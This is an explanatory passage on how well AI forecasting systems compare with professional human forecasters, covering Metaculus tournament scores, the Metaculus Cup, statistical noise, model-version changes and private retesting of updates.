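The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with people on the same questions at the same time, so the complaint about old human forecasts doesn't apply. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and picks the ten best bots for a team by their results on separate questions, so a lucky run on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against a team of ten professionals in each season, where zero means the teams did equally well.

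| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that if the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the bots gave it about 41%. The summer gap, on questions from May to August, is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The p-value suggests that either team could really be ahead by up to about 6 points, but the bots no longer have the large deficit they had in 2025.

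Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring, Metaculus found that bot teams got worse as they grew beyond about ten members. Averaging many forecasters usually helps, but weak bots can make the average less accurate, and many bots probably make the same mistakes because they run on the same few models.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before. In August, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had cautioned in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that results like these are closer to exhibition matches than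 to strict head-to-head tests.

Luck also matters more in the Cup, which has only about fifty questions a season (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In Metaculus' spring tournament for bots, the winner's average score had a margin of error of 3.7 points over 288 questions. Over 50 questions the margin would be about 9 points, while only 5 points separated first place from tenth. The Cup win is good evidence that the best AI systems are among the top forecasters, but weak evidence about which of them is best.

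### Whether a new version inherits the record

A surgeon's skill changes slowly, but a company can replace an AI model overnight and keep its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The model on a leaderboard may also differ from the one released to the public. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the Arena. When the public version was ranked later, it came 32nd.

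A newer model isn't always a better forecaster either. Metaculus gave 65 bots of its own the same instructions, so they differed mainly in the model they used. In spring 2026, the bot running GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points, while the one running its successor, GPT-5.2, averaged 8.6. The difference could be due to chance, but these results don't support the assumption that upgrading would improve forecasts.

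The record also depends on the software around the model, which searches for news, splits up the question and combines several answers. None of Metaculus' own bots, which use a simple set of instructions, reached the top ten in spring 2026, although their competitors could use the same models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software improves accuracy about as much as nine months of progress in the models. A buyer who licenses only the model therefore can't count on getting the accuracy of the whole system.

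Live forecasting tests are slow to settle these doubts. AI systems can produce almost unlimited forecasts, but no one can score them until the outcomes are known. ForecastBench ranks a system on its main leaderboard only after 50 days, and a company may release another version soon afterwards. Its preliminary ranking takes about ten days but covers only questions drawn from databases. Finding human superforecasters took much longer.

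For work with known answers, a buyer can keep a private set of questions and repeat the test after every update. Suppose the old version got 450 of 500 questions right. The new version corrects 20 of the old mistakes but gets 45 other questions wrong, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If the update had made no real difference, a net change of 25 or more would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the buyer can reject the update the same day. The questions have to stay private, and they should resemble the real work, because a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how far AI systems' success on ordinary forecasting questions extends to other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.
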